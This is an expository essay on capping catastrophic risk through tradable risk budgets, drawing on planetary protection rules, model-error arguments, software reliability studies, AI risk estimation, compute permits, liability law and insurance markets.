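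Whether the spore limit is safe enough still depends on the disputed probability of growth. With the other factors again set to 1, a lander carrying 3 × 10⁵ organisms has a risk below 10⁻⁴ only if the growth probability is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Anyone who considers the limit safe enough implicitly accepts some such figure. Not having to state it probably made agreement easier, since engineers could comply without settling a question about Mars that nobody could answer.

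A more serious loss for risk contracts is the shared budget, because the spore limits apply to each spacecraft. Ten landers may carry ten times as many spores as one. COSPAR could have kept a shared budget with a measurable unit by capping the total number of spores that all countries sent to Mars and dividing that total among them. Countries could even have traded their shares.

### What remains in the current policy

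COSPAR's current policy (2026) keeps the old figure of 10⁻³ as the default limit on the chance of contaminating a planetary body during the period of biological exploration, where no other numerical rule applies. For Mars, that period is now 50 years from the launch of each spacecraft, so it restarts with every mission. The policy sets no national shares and does not subtract missions from a common total. Ten missions that each ran a 10⁻³ risk would together bring the chance of contamination to about 1 percent.

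The policy still uses probabilities elsewhere, mostly where the calculation does not depend on whether microbes would grow. A Mars orbiter may have at most a 1 percent chance of hitting the planet in its first 20 years and 5 percent in the following 30, unless it meets the spore limits for a lander. Launch vehicles may have at most a 10⁻⁴ chance of impact over 50 years. Landers may carry up to 5 × 10⁵ spores in total, with no more than 3 × 10⁵ on surfaces. According to COSPAR, these spore limits evolved from earlier probability calculations.

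The newest rules, for icy bodies such as Jupiter's moon Europa, return to a probability limit. An orbiter must have less than a 10⁻⁴ chance of introducing a living organism into an environment warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years. No known organism from Earth can reproduce below that temperature. The rules therefore require an estimate of whether microbes would reach somewhere warm enough, which is easier than estimating whether they would grow. The limit again applies to each mission separately.

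COSPAR sets no acceptable probability for samples brought back from Mars, where the possible harm is to life on Earth. Its policy absolutely prohibits a destructive impact on return and requires that all unsterilized material, and any unsterilized hardware that has touched Mars, be contained. If the container seems to have failed and sterilization is impossible, the spacecraft must not return to Earth. But any container has some chance of leaking, so its designers still have to decide what chance is acceptable.

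## Whether the risk of an action can be measured

COSPAR's analysts only had to keep the total risk below one in a thousand, but they could not settle one factor in their formula, the chance that a microbe would grow on Mars. Holders of risk contracts would have to work with probabilities near 10⁻¹² for every kind of dangerous action. Several readers of the 2016 post thought this was impossible.

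### The exchange under the 2016 post

One commenter wrote that measuring a probability of world destruction as small as 10⁻¹² seemed very hard, especially if most of the danger comes from conflict. A government considering a threat against a rival, for example, would have to know whether the threat makes a world-ending war more or less likely, and by how much. SquirrelInHell replied that a holder needs only an upper bound on the probability, and that engineers could establish such bounds for technical systems.

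Another commenter drew on Nassim Taleb's books about "black swans", rare disasters that no one's models predicted, and gave the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. Its partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, and the commenter said their models had put a low upper bound on its risk. The commenter added that when people price risk with a particular model, they take less of the risk it measures and often more of the risk it leaves out.

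Someone else suggested that reinsurers might be able to price dangers that insiders overlook. The commenter answered that nobody knows about unknown dangers. SquirrelInHell accepted that black swans exist but saw no reason to give up on calculation, since designers still need guidance.

The reply about upper bounds is logically sound. If every risk charge is at least as high as the true probability, Boole's inequality keeps the total within the cap. But a bound must also be low enough to use. A holder who relied on the trivial upper bound of 1 could never do anything. For the government's threat, a cautious bound might be the total probability of a world-ending war that year. If that were 1 in 1,000, it would be 200 million times the post's starting budget of 5 × 10⁻¹².

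Some tiny probabilities are easy to establish. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) repeats a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody could run a lottery without correctly predicting chances below one in a million. The chance of winning two such lotteries with one ticket each is below one in a trillion. But this figure assumes that the draws are fair and independent, and the chance that somebody has rigged both is surely higher than one in a trillion.

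### When the argument behind the number is wrong

Ord and his co-authors generalize this point. A safety report can give the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it gives a bound of 10⁻¹², the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in a million if it were. The true figure is then

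10⁻¹² × 0.999 + 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³,

or about 10⁻⁹. With one unit again equal to 10⁻¹², the right charge is about 1,000 units instead of 1. A laboratory that trusted the report would deduct a fifth of its starting budget of 5 units for an action that uses 200 times the whole budget.

Nearly all of this risk comes from model error, the chance that the argument is wrong, so calculating a lower probability of disaster barely reduces the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which a particle physicist spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw stay the same, a bound of 10⁻⁴⁰ also gives a total risk of 10⁻⁹.

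Doubt about an argument could in principle raise or lower a risk estimate, but it raises an estimate as low as 10⁻¹² because almost any alternative figure is higher.

The result depends heavily on the risk that remains if the argument is flawed. The next table keeps the bound at 10⁻¹² and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total probability | Charge in units |
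|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁶ | about 1 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁹ | about 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 2 × 10⁻¹² | about 2 |

Ord and colleagues think the hardest number to estimate is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Their example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 percent. They think it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

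The estimates of how often arguments fail have a better basis. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the biomedical papers in one large database. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, but physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

A flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation:

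- Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from its loss of heat. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which keeps the planet warm, so the theory was inadequate.
- In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers knew the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.
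- Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues think a 1-in-1,000 chance of error per simple calculation is reasonable for risk analysts.

The safety case for RHIC, the American collider that Posner discussed, shows how these errors accumulate. One concern was strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. One influential paper put this risk at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong.

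Physicists had also made a wider argument, that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe and the Earth and the visible stars have survived them. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. Their corrected calculation still gave a risk below 10⁻¹² a year. A safety argument can be flawed and its conclusion still true, which is the best reason to put the probability of catastrophe, given a flaw in the argument, well below 1.

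This reasoning need not forbid every action that can't be proven safe, such as dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues argue that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Risk contracts would have to change before their holders could use this argument, because Rule 2 charges for the chance that an action destroys the world and gives no credit for disasters that it prevents. A workable rule would charge only for the increase in risk compared with not acting.

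The correction is large even for someone with little confidence in the method. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In the first example, the estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻¹² + 0.1 × 10⁻⁹, or about 10⁻¹⁰, which is 100 units and twenty times the starting budget.

### Adding more arguments

Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments, as a 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC did. Physicists expect any black hole made there to evaporate at once. If that is wrong, the collider's black holes could be dangerous even though similar ones from cosmic rays are harmless, but only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which also seems unlikely. If both arguments fail, the survival of dense stars such as white dwarfs indicates that the black holes would grow too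 slowly to matter.

Suppose each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three arguments fail is 10⁻⁹. If the remaining risk in that case is one in a million, the total risk is 10⁻¹⁵, or a thousandth of a unit. Now suppose one in a hundred flaws in the first argument comes from a mistaken assumption that also invalidates the other two. The chance that all three fail is then at least 10⁻⁵, and the total risk is about 10⁻¹¹, or 10 units. The laboratory can no longer afford the experiment, even though each argument is as reliable as before.

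The value of extra arguments therefore depends on whether people who work separately make different mistakes. Computer scientists have tested this for programs.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side and the system follows the majority, so it should fail only when most versions make a mistake at once. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, examined whether the mistakes are unrelated.

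Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared every answer with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

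Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. But several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes the conclusion that the data rule out independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

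A likely reason is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed their work. The experiment used one problem and only students, so it cannot establish how often professional teams make the same mistakes as one another. But it does show that people who work separately can still make the same errors.

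Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculate how much a system's estimated reliability depends on assuming that its component versions fail independently. In their example, three versions of a program each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given run, and the system fails if at least two of them do. If the failures are independent, the chance of system failure per run is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹². With one run per second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. If the failures are not independent, that hourly chance could be anything from zero to about 1 percent. Engineers who knew each version's failure rate exactly could therefore still not know the system's failure rate to within a factor of a million.

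The checking modules in SquirrelInHell's example are a more favorable case because they check for accidentally flipped bits, which are mainly a hardware fault. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to treat hardware faults as independent when the components have separate casings, separate power supplies and good shielding. There is no such assurance for programming errors, which come from human reasoning.

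Even hardware can fail from an overlooked common cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system designed to survive the loss of any one of them.

Writing extra versions of a program used to be expensive, but language models now write code cheaply. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting again with writing many programs from one specification. If one model writes them all, the programs seem at least as likely to share mistakes as those written by students who took similar courses.

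### What testing can establish

A laboratory might avoid these assumptions by testing the whole system, but this takes too long when the failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli give the example of a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure would still be too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

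The same problem applies to risk contracts. Someone who sees no failure in *n* independent trials can be 95 percent confident that the chance of failure per trial is below about 3/*n*. A bound of 10⁻¹² therefore requires 3 trillion trials without a failure, which would take about 95,000 years at one trial per second. Only components can be tested this way, because repeating an experiment that might destroy the world would risk destroying it.

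Developers usually repair the bugs they find during testing, so they might extrapolate a program's improvement to predict its failure rate. Butler and Finelli try this with data from an earlier study. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs at first but on less than 0.1 percent after five repairs. If that trend continued, about 17 repairs would bring the failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a program that handles one input a minute. But finding the last of those bugs would take 42 years, even if tests ran a thousand times faster than normal use. For the six programs in the study, the estimated testing time ranged from 19 to 66 years.

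It is also hard to confirm by testing that software versions fail independently. For a three-version system to fail with a probability below 10⁻⁹, each pair of versions must fail together with a probability below 10⁻⁹. Demonstrating that takes about as many trials as testing the complete system. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification would avoid those trials, but the specification may leave something out, so a risk of model error remains.

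### The Space Shuttle estimates

SquirrelInHell gave rocket engineering as an example of a field that calculates such risks in practice. The Space Shuttle is a well-known test of such calculations. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the *Challenger*. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

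NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the chance of loss had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as managers claimed, the probability of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The observed loss rate was more than a thousand times what the managers claimed, so their figure failed as an upper bound.

The engineers' estimate was roughly right, so the case is not an argument against estimating risk in general. Engineers can check a chance of 1 in 100 against the record of earlier rockets, because failures that common soon appear. But no such record exists for a chance of 10⁻¹², and people whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand might never be able to settle the disagreement. Even honest analysts would have this problem, though organizations may also have reasons to prefer the low figure.

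### How trade seeks out underpriced risks

Molloy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate security risks accurately. They argue that limiting the number of risk tokens puts a numerical bound on damage "even if the risk calculations are not accurate". They add that clearance systems depend on the same guesses without making them explicit.

A limited supply of tokens limits how many employees can use, but whether it also limits the damage depends on which risks the estimates get wrong. Suppose 100 possible actions are equally useful and each has a true expected harm of 1 unit. The security office prices half of them at 0.5 tokens and the other half at 2. The average price is 1.25 tokens, so the office overestimates the harm on average. It issues 50 tokens, intending to limit harm to 50 units.

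If employees chose actions at random, 50 tokens would cover about 40 actions, and the harm would be 40. But an action worth $100 brings $200 per token at a price of 0.5 and only $50 per token at a price of 2. Employees therefore take all 50 underpriced actions first, using 25 tokens. The other 25 tokens buy 12.5 overpriced actions, on average. The total harm is 62.5, which is 25% above the cap.

A stricter cap makes the error proportionally worse:

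| Tokens issued | Underpriced actions | Overpriced actions | True harm | Harm per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 1.25 |
| 75 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1.0 |
| 125 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.8 |

With 125 tokens, employees take every action, and the harm stays below the cap because the office overestimates risk on average. With 25, employees take only the actions whose risk the office has underestimated. Trade strengthens this effect, because whoever has a project with an underestimated risk can outbid everyone else for tokens. The commenter made a similar point about Long-Term Capital Management, that people move toward the risks their model leaves out.

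IBM's simulation could hardly detect the problem, because it excluded large errors in the estimates and its fixed queues kept employees from looking for bargains.

The guarantee holds again if the office knows the worst error it could have made. If no price is less than half the true risk, issuing 25 tokens limits harm to 50 units, as in the first row. If the worst price could be a thousandth of the true risk, the size of the gap in the model-error example, the office would have to issue a thousandth as many tokens, and correctly priced projects would get almost none. The cap on harm therefore requires a sound upper bound on the risk of every action, not just a correct average. A danger that nobody has thought of has a price of zero, so reducing the supply of tokens cannot limit it.

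### Whether a rough number is better than none

Supporters of risk contracts can answer that every alternative has the same weakness. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this case by comparing AI with the *Challenger* launch. The engineers who warned against that launch had no large statistical trials to guide them. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgment, and when doing nothing is also a choice, they have no better basis for a decision.

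A decision made without a numerical risk estimate still implies one. Suppose a regulator approves an experiment that would bring benefits of $1 million. At the earlier value of $80,000 per unit of risk, the approval makes sense only if the risk is below 12.5 units. Stating that figure, rather than just calling the experiment safe, gives physicists a specific claim to dispute.

This defense seems right for a single decision, where a rough estimate replaces a vague impression, but it is less convincing for a market. Once people can buy the right to act on an estimate, they have a reason to search for estimates that are too low. In the token example, this pushed total risk above the cap even though prices were cautious on average. An equal error in every price would do less harm. If all estimates were too low by a factor of ten, total risk would be ten times the cap, but rights would still go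 to the most valuable projects.

A minimum charge could limit the worst errors. For example, a regulator could charge at least 1,000 units, or 10⁻⁹, for any new kind of experiment, however low its calculated risk, to cover the chance that the safety argument is wrong. The smaller cap of 7.4 in a million would then allow at most 7,400 such experiments. But the charge for most of them would no longer depend on their calculated risk, so the regulator would in effect be limiting their number. A developer would also gain nothing from making a design safer once its calculated risk was below the minimum. The minimum would have to vary with the quality of the evidence, so that a developer could lower it by paying for an independent check.

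### Risk estimates for frontier AI

SquirrelInHell thought that verifiable upper bounds on risk were possible in technical fields such as AI. Ten years later, researchers have begun to quantify some of the risks of the most capable AI systems, but they are far from establishing such bounds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls risk modeling for these systems "nascent" compared with established practice in other safety-critical industries.

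The most detailed method described comes from Murray and colleagues (2025). Analysts choose representative scenarios and break each into a sequence of events with measurable parameters. They estimate how much harm would occur without AI, then use benchmark results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes each parameter. Finally, they combine the parameters into an overall estimate. Researchers have applied this approach to nine models of cyber risk.

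Using invented numbers, one might calculate the harm AI adds through ransomware attacks on small companies as follows. Without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $50,000, for a total of $1 million. With AI, they make 2,000 attempts and 3 percent succeed, so the total is $3 million, of which AI accounts for $2 million. If the number of attempts and the success rate with AI could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total with AI lies anywhere between $750,000 and $12 million, and the harm due to AI could be anywhere from slightly below zero to $11 million.

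Such estimates are useful for deciding which safeguards to build, but they concern a kind of harm that happens often enough to supply data. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no relevant historical record for loss of control over an AI system. Analysts can ask experts instead, although the limits of that method for frontier AI remain underexplored.

Regulation does not yet require risk estimates that a developer could subtract from a risk budget. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) accepts a probability distribution, but it also accepts a score such as "moderate" or a matrix entry such as low probability and high impact. No one can add two "moderate" risks and compare the sum with a cap. Requiring precise figures would not solve the problem, because a single number can hide uncertainty and encourage false precision.

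AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds. If a model can perform a dangerous task, the company adds safeguards or holds back the model. A capability is easier to test than a probability of harm, but it is only a proxy for the risk. The European code requires a safety margin for errors in the assessment, which companies often leave out. Companies also apply thresholds differently, whereas in American aviation a government agency sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for everyone.

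Companies also tend to judge each type of risk separately, without explaining how to combine the risks into a total. A shared cap would require a total for each developer and then a sum across all developers.

Some researchers want developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the probability of catastrophe stays below a stated limit while a system is in use. This is close to the upper bound that SquirrelInHell asked for. But a safety case cannot rule out dangers that its authors have not identified, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that it may create a false sense of safety. Any figure it gives also assumes that the argument is sound, so readers would still have to add the chance of model error themselves.

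### Permits for computing power

A regulator who cannot measure the risk of AI could instead cap something countable, as COSPAR did with spores. Computing power is the obvious candidate. Two proposals from 2026 would make rights to it tradable, but neither sets a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to make AI more efficient, reduce its emissions and help smaller companies compete. Their system covers inference, the computing that a finished model uses to answer users. They leave training uncapped because they fear that a general limit would hold back research. Each company would receive free allowances of electrical power according to the formula

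allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the amount of computing the company does, the benchmark is a standard amount of power per computation, and the assistance factor lets the regulator favor or penalize particular companies. Efficient companies would have allowances left over to sell.

Bornstein and Bedi show that a company uses less computing when it must also use up an allowance for each computation. In their model, a company that pays *a* per computation uses (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) computations, where *k* describes how quickly more computing improves its results. An allowance price of *b* raises the cost per computation to *a* + *b*. If *k* = *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the company halves its computing.

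This result depends entirely on the price, which the model takes as given. The allocation formula also gives a company more allowances when its output grows, so total computing could keep rising. For catastrophic risk, the larger problem is that a company could train a dangerous AI model without using any allowances.

The other proposal is Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues that *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes and analyzes. Countries would cap their total production of robots and computing hardware, sell permits to the highest bidder, and let companies trade them. Citizens would receive the revenue as a dividend. This plan is much closer to the auction of risk rights described earlier, because the total is fixed in advance.

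Growiec and colleagues assess the permits only as a way to share wealth. In their model, the permits work like a tax on hardware combined with a universal basic income, though they are harder to evade because a company must buy them before it builds anything. The permits reduce income inequality but leave ownership of the machines concentrated. The analysis assumes that humanity avoids an AI takeover, so it provides no evidence on whether the cap would make one less likely.

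Hardware has advantages over a probability of 10⁻¹² as a unit of trade. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, quantities from different companies can be added together, and trading can start before anyone settles how dangerous AI is. Buyers also cannot profit from an error in a risk estimate, because no estimate is used to set the price.

Companies can profit from differences in danger that permits based on computing don't measure. Suppose two training runs use the same amount of computing, but one has a risk of 1 unit and produces a weather model, while the other has a risk of 10,000 units and produces a model for designing viruses. Both need the same number of permits, and the company that expects more profit gets them. Total computing can therefore stay constant while total risk rises 10,000-fold.

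The relation between computing and capability also changes over time. Bornstein and Bedi cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched leading models at a fraction of their cost after American export controls restricted its access to chips. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a cap left unchanged for ten years would allow about a thousand times as much capability per chip by the end. The price of permits would itself encourage companies to get more capability from less computing. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap without knowing exactly how fast methods were improving.

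Computing permits don't reward developers for making a project safer. Under a risk contract, a developer who halves a project's risk needs half as much risk budget and can sell the rest. A computing cap offers no such saving, and safety tests that need computing take up permits the developer could have used for a more profitable product.

A regulator could require no permits for safety tests and more permits for dangerous uses, such as ten times as many for a model trained on virus data. This brings back part of the measurement problem, because someone must judge which uses are more dangerous and by how much. Experts can probably defend a ratio of ten to one more easily than a probability of 10⁻¹². But even with the right ratios, nobody would know how much risk the whole cap allows.

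## Getting honest risk estimates from those who know

A holder of risk contracts may knowingly report too low a risk, whereas Lord Kelvin believed his figure for the age of the Earth and the designers of Castle Bravo believed theirs for its yield. Under rule 2, holders calculate their own charges. They usually know more about their projects than anyone else does, and every unit they leave out saves them budget. Suppose a laboratory privately puts the risk of an experiment at 1,000 units, or 10⁻⁹, but reports 1 unit. At $80,000 per unit, the false report saves it about $80 million.

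### Why punishment comes too late

Almost every lie of this kind would go unnoticed. If a billion laboratories each ran such an experiment once, about one would cause a catastrophe, and all the others would look as safe as they had claimed. IBM's penalty for inaccurate predictions applies to profits, which an employer can see within months, but a court would learn of a false risk report only through the catastrophe. A fine with a one-in-a-billion chance of being imposed would have to be $80 quadrillion to cancel a gain of $80 million, which equals the value given earlier for all human lives together.

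No laboratory could pay that. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they may cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with $100,000 of liability the same as one with $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

Let *x* be the cost of precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the owner's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes

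*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

but an owner who must pay for any harm minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × (the smaller of *y* and *h*).

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person expects to pay only $1,000. An $800 safety device that halves the chance of an accident would prevent $5,000 of expected harm but save the person only $500, so the person wouldn't buy it. By the same arithmetic, a laboratory with $1 billion would treat a unit of extinction risk as costing it a tenth of a cent, even if a court could still collect.

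A negligence rule, under which owners pay only if they neglected proper precautions, works better. Without the device the owner expects to pay $1,000, while buying it costs $800 and removes the liability, so it is now worthwhile. But the court has to know what the proper precautions are, and for a new kind of experiment it would probably have to ask the laboratory. Shavell also considers making parent companies liable and sending people to prison. Both can influence people who have little money to lose, although somebody still has to discover the false report.

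Extinction removes even these incentives. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. In one example, a manager asks an adviser for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt within three months. An adviser who gets paid only at the end of that period does best to answer zero, because a bankrupt firm will not pay anyone.

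The same thing happens with the Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts. A forecaster who gives an event the probability *q* loses (1 − *q*)² if it happens and *q*² if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, the average loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. If the event ends the world, nobody collects the first part. The rest is smallest when *q* = 0, whatever the true risk.

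### Making laboratories insure

An insurer has a reason to distrust a low risk estimate, because it pays if the estimate is wrong. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the paper on pricing virology research, suggests in policy notes that the law should require insurance for research that could have catastrophic consequences. He would start with work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A laboratory would be liable for the direct results of its work, such as the accidental or deliberate release of a virus it had made, but not for what other people did with its published findings.

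The notes use the example of the 2007 Pirbright accident, in which foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory. An outbreak of the disease in 2001 had caused £8 billion of damage, so the escape could have cost far more than it did. If the laboratory had been liable for part of the cost, it might have taken stricter precautions. Cotton-Barratt argues that existing safety rules mainly protect laboratory workers rather than the public. An insurer might insist on the highest biosafety level, or on viruses engineered so that they cannot spread outside the laboratory.

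The law has to require people to buy cover because those who most need it have the least reason to buy it. If Shavell's owner, who has $30,000, bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the owner would otherwise leave to the victims.

In the $1 million example, the fair premium for $500,000 of compulsory cover is $5,000, so the owner faces half the expected harm before deciding whether to go ahead. The $800 device lowers the premium by $2,500, so the owner buys it. This works only if the insurer can observe the precautions. If it can't, and the law requires full cover, the owner in Shavell's model takes no care, since the premium is the same either way and the insurer pays for any accident.

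He gives the example of an electricity company with $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover. It might stop paying for extra inspections and better training if they didn't affect its premium. Without insurance, it would at least risk losing its own $200 million.

Insurers try to observe their customers. The Institute for Law & AI explains that insurers benefit directly from any reduction in risk after they sell a policy, and that lower risks let them offer lower premiums and win customers. Car insurers pay for safety training and install devices that record how people drive. An inspector can likewise check a laboratory's air filters, but would find it harder to check whether tired technicians follow the rules at night. Most of the laboratory's private knowledge is probably about things that are similarly hard to check.

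A regulator could instead allow only laboratories with large assets of their own to operate. Shavell finds that this can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful owners are, because the owner's money stays at stake. But it also shuts out some owners who should be allowed to operate. For example, the owner of a chemical plant with an expected accident cost of $100,000 may gladly pay that amount but not have the millions of dollars that a rare accident could cost.

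An insurance premium implies a probability that a regulator could charge to a risk budget. If an insurer asks $100,000 a year for $1 billion of cover, it presumably puts the annual chance of a full payout below 1 in 10,000. The premium also includes expenses and profit, so dividing it by the cover tends to overstate the insurer's estimate, which suits a scheme that needs upper bounds. But this is the chance of a billion-dollar accident, and the regulator would need a separate budget for accidents of that size, because 1 in 10,000 would be 100 million units on the extinction scale.

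For bigger disasters, the insurer becomes judgment-proof too. In response to the objection that nobody would insure such risks, Cotton-Barratt proposes capping the cover the law can require, perhaps at some billions of dollars, and accepts that premiums would not reflect the worst losses. At $10 million per life, an outbreak that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, and a $5 billion policy would cover 0.05 percent of it. Very small probabilities are also a problem. The fair premium for a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $1 billion is $1, which is too little for any insurer to pay for an inspection.

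Critics may also say that the risks are too hard to model. Cotton-Barratt replies that insurers already cover terrorism, which is arguably harder to model. That seems a fair answer for moderate outbreaks, where an insurer that misjudges the risk can lose money and survive to correct its prices.

### Letting rival insurers bet

A laboratory can choose the cheapest insurer, which may be the one that has underestimated the risk the most. Car accidents are frequent enough that an insurer that underestimates them must raise its prices or go bankrupt, but for rare disasters this correction comes too late. *Secondary Risk Markets* proposes letting other insurers profit from correcting a price that is too low, though it calls the idea half-baked.

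In the post's example, Alice wants to borrow a $1,000 camera for a photo shoot. Bob puts the chance that she breaks it at 5 percent, and Carol puts it at 9 percent. Bob would insure Alice for $51, which leaves him an expected profit of $1. Carol would pay Bob the same $51 for a promise of $1,000 if the camera breaks, because she values that promise at $90.

At $70, Bob and Carol would each expect to gain $20 from such a bet. The author wants Alice to face this price rather than $51. If the shoot is worth $80 to her, it should go ahead despite Carol's doubts, but if it is worth only $60, it should not, even though Bob is optimistic.

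A regulator estimates the possible damage, *X*, and whoever insures the activity posts a bond of 2*X*. Half is reserved for the victims. The insurer must offer the other half for sale as "synthetic risk", meaning claims that pay out if the accident happens. For the camera, Bob posts $2,000 and offers a hundred claims that pay $10 each, one for every percentage point of probability. The cheapest claim costs 5 cents, and each one after that costs 10 cents more.

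Bob buys back the first five himself, for $1.25 in total, because he thinks they cost too little. The money goes from one of his pockets to the other. Carol then considers the rest:

| $10 claim | Price | Carol's expected gain | Bob's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | $0.55 | $0.35 | $0.05 |
| Seventh | $0.65 | $0.25 | $0.15 |
| Eighth | $0.75 | $0.15 | $0.25 |
| Ninth | $0.85 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
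| Tenth | $0.95 | −$0.05 | not sold |

Carol buys four claims for $2.80, and each side expects to gain 80 cents. Anyone else can post a bond and sell more claims, so trading can continue until the price settles near 7 percent. Money then moves from bad forecasters to good ones; for example, if Alice breaks cameras 5 percent of the time, Carol loses money to Bob on average.

The trades don't by themselves make Alice pay more. One commenter remarked that she seemed to get her insurance for $51 while Bob and Carol made a side bet that didn't involve her. The author replied that her contract with Bob could tie the premium to the market price, or that Bob could pass the cost of posting the claims on to her. It matters little to everyone else whether Alice or Bob pays, as long as the payer is someone who makes the activity possible.

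A more damaging objection is that Bob can buy back all the claims, as he did the first five. That would leave ordinary insurance between two parties, and the author conceded that this might break the scheme. An honest Bob would rather sell, since he expects to profit from Carol's mistake, but an insurer who knows that his estimate is too low has a motive to buy everything back. A commenter suggested requiring anyone who insures Alice at some rate to offer other insurers at least as much cover at every higher rate. If Bob charged Alice $51 for a risk he knew to be 9 percent, Carol could buy another $1,000 of cover from him for just over $51, and his expected loss would double.

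Other objections become more serious as the probabilities shrink. Carol's claims pay if the camera breaks, which gives her a reason to break it. The commenter who raised this thought the temptation was weak when the probability is not tiny and the bets are no larger than the damage. But while $1,000 buys a claim to $20,000 at a price of 5 percent, it buys a claim to $1 billion at a price of one in a million, which would tempt many people to sabotage a laboratory.

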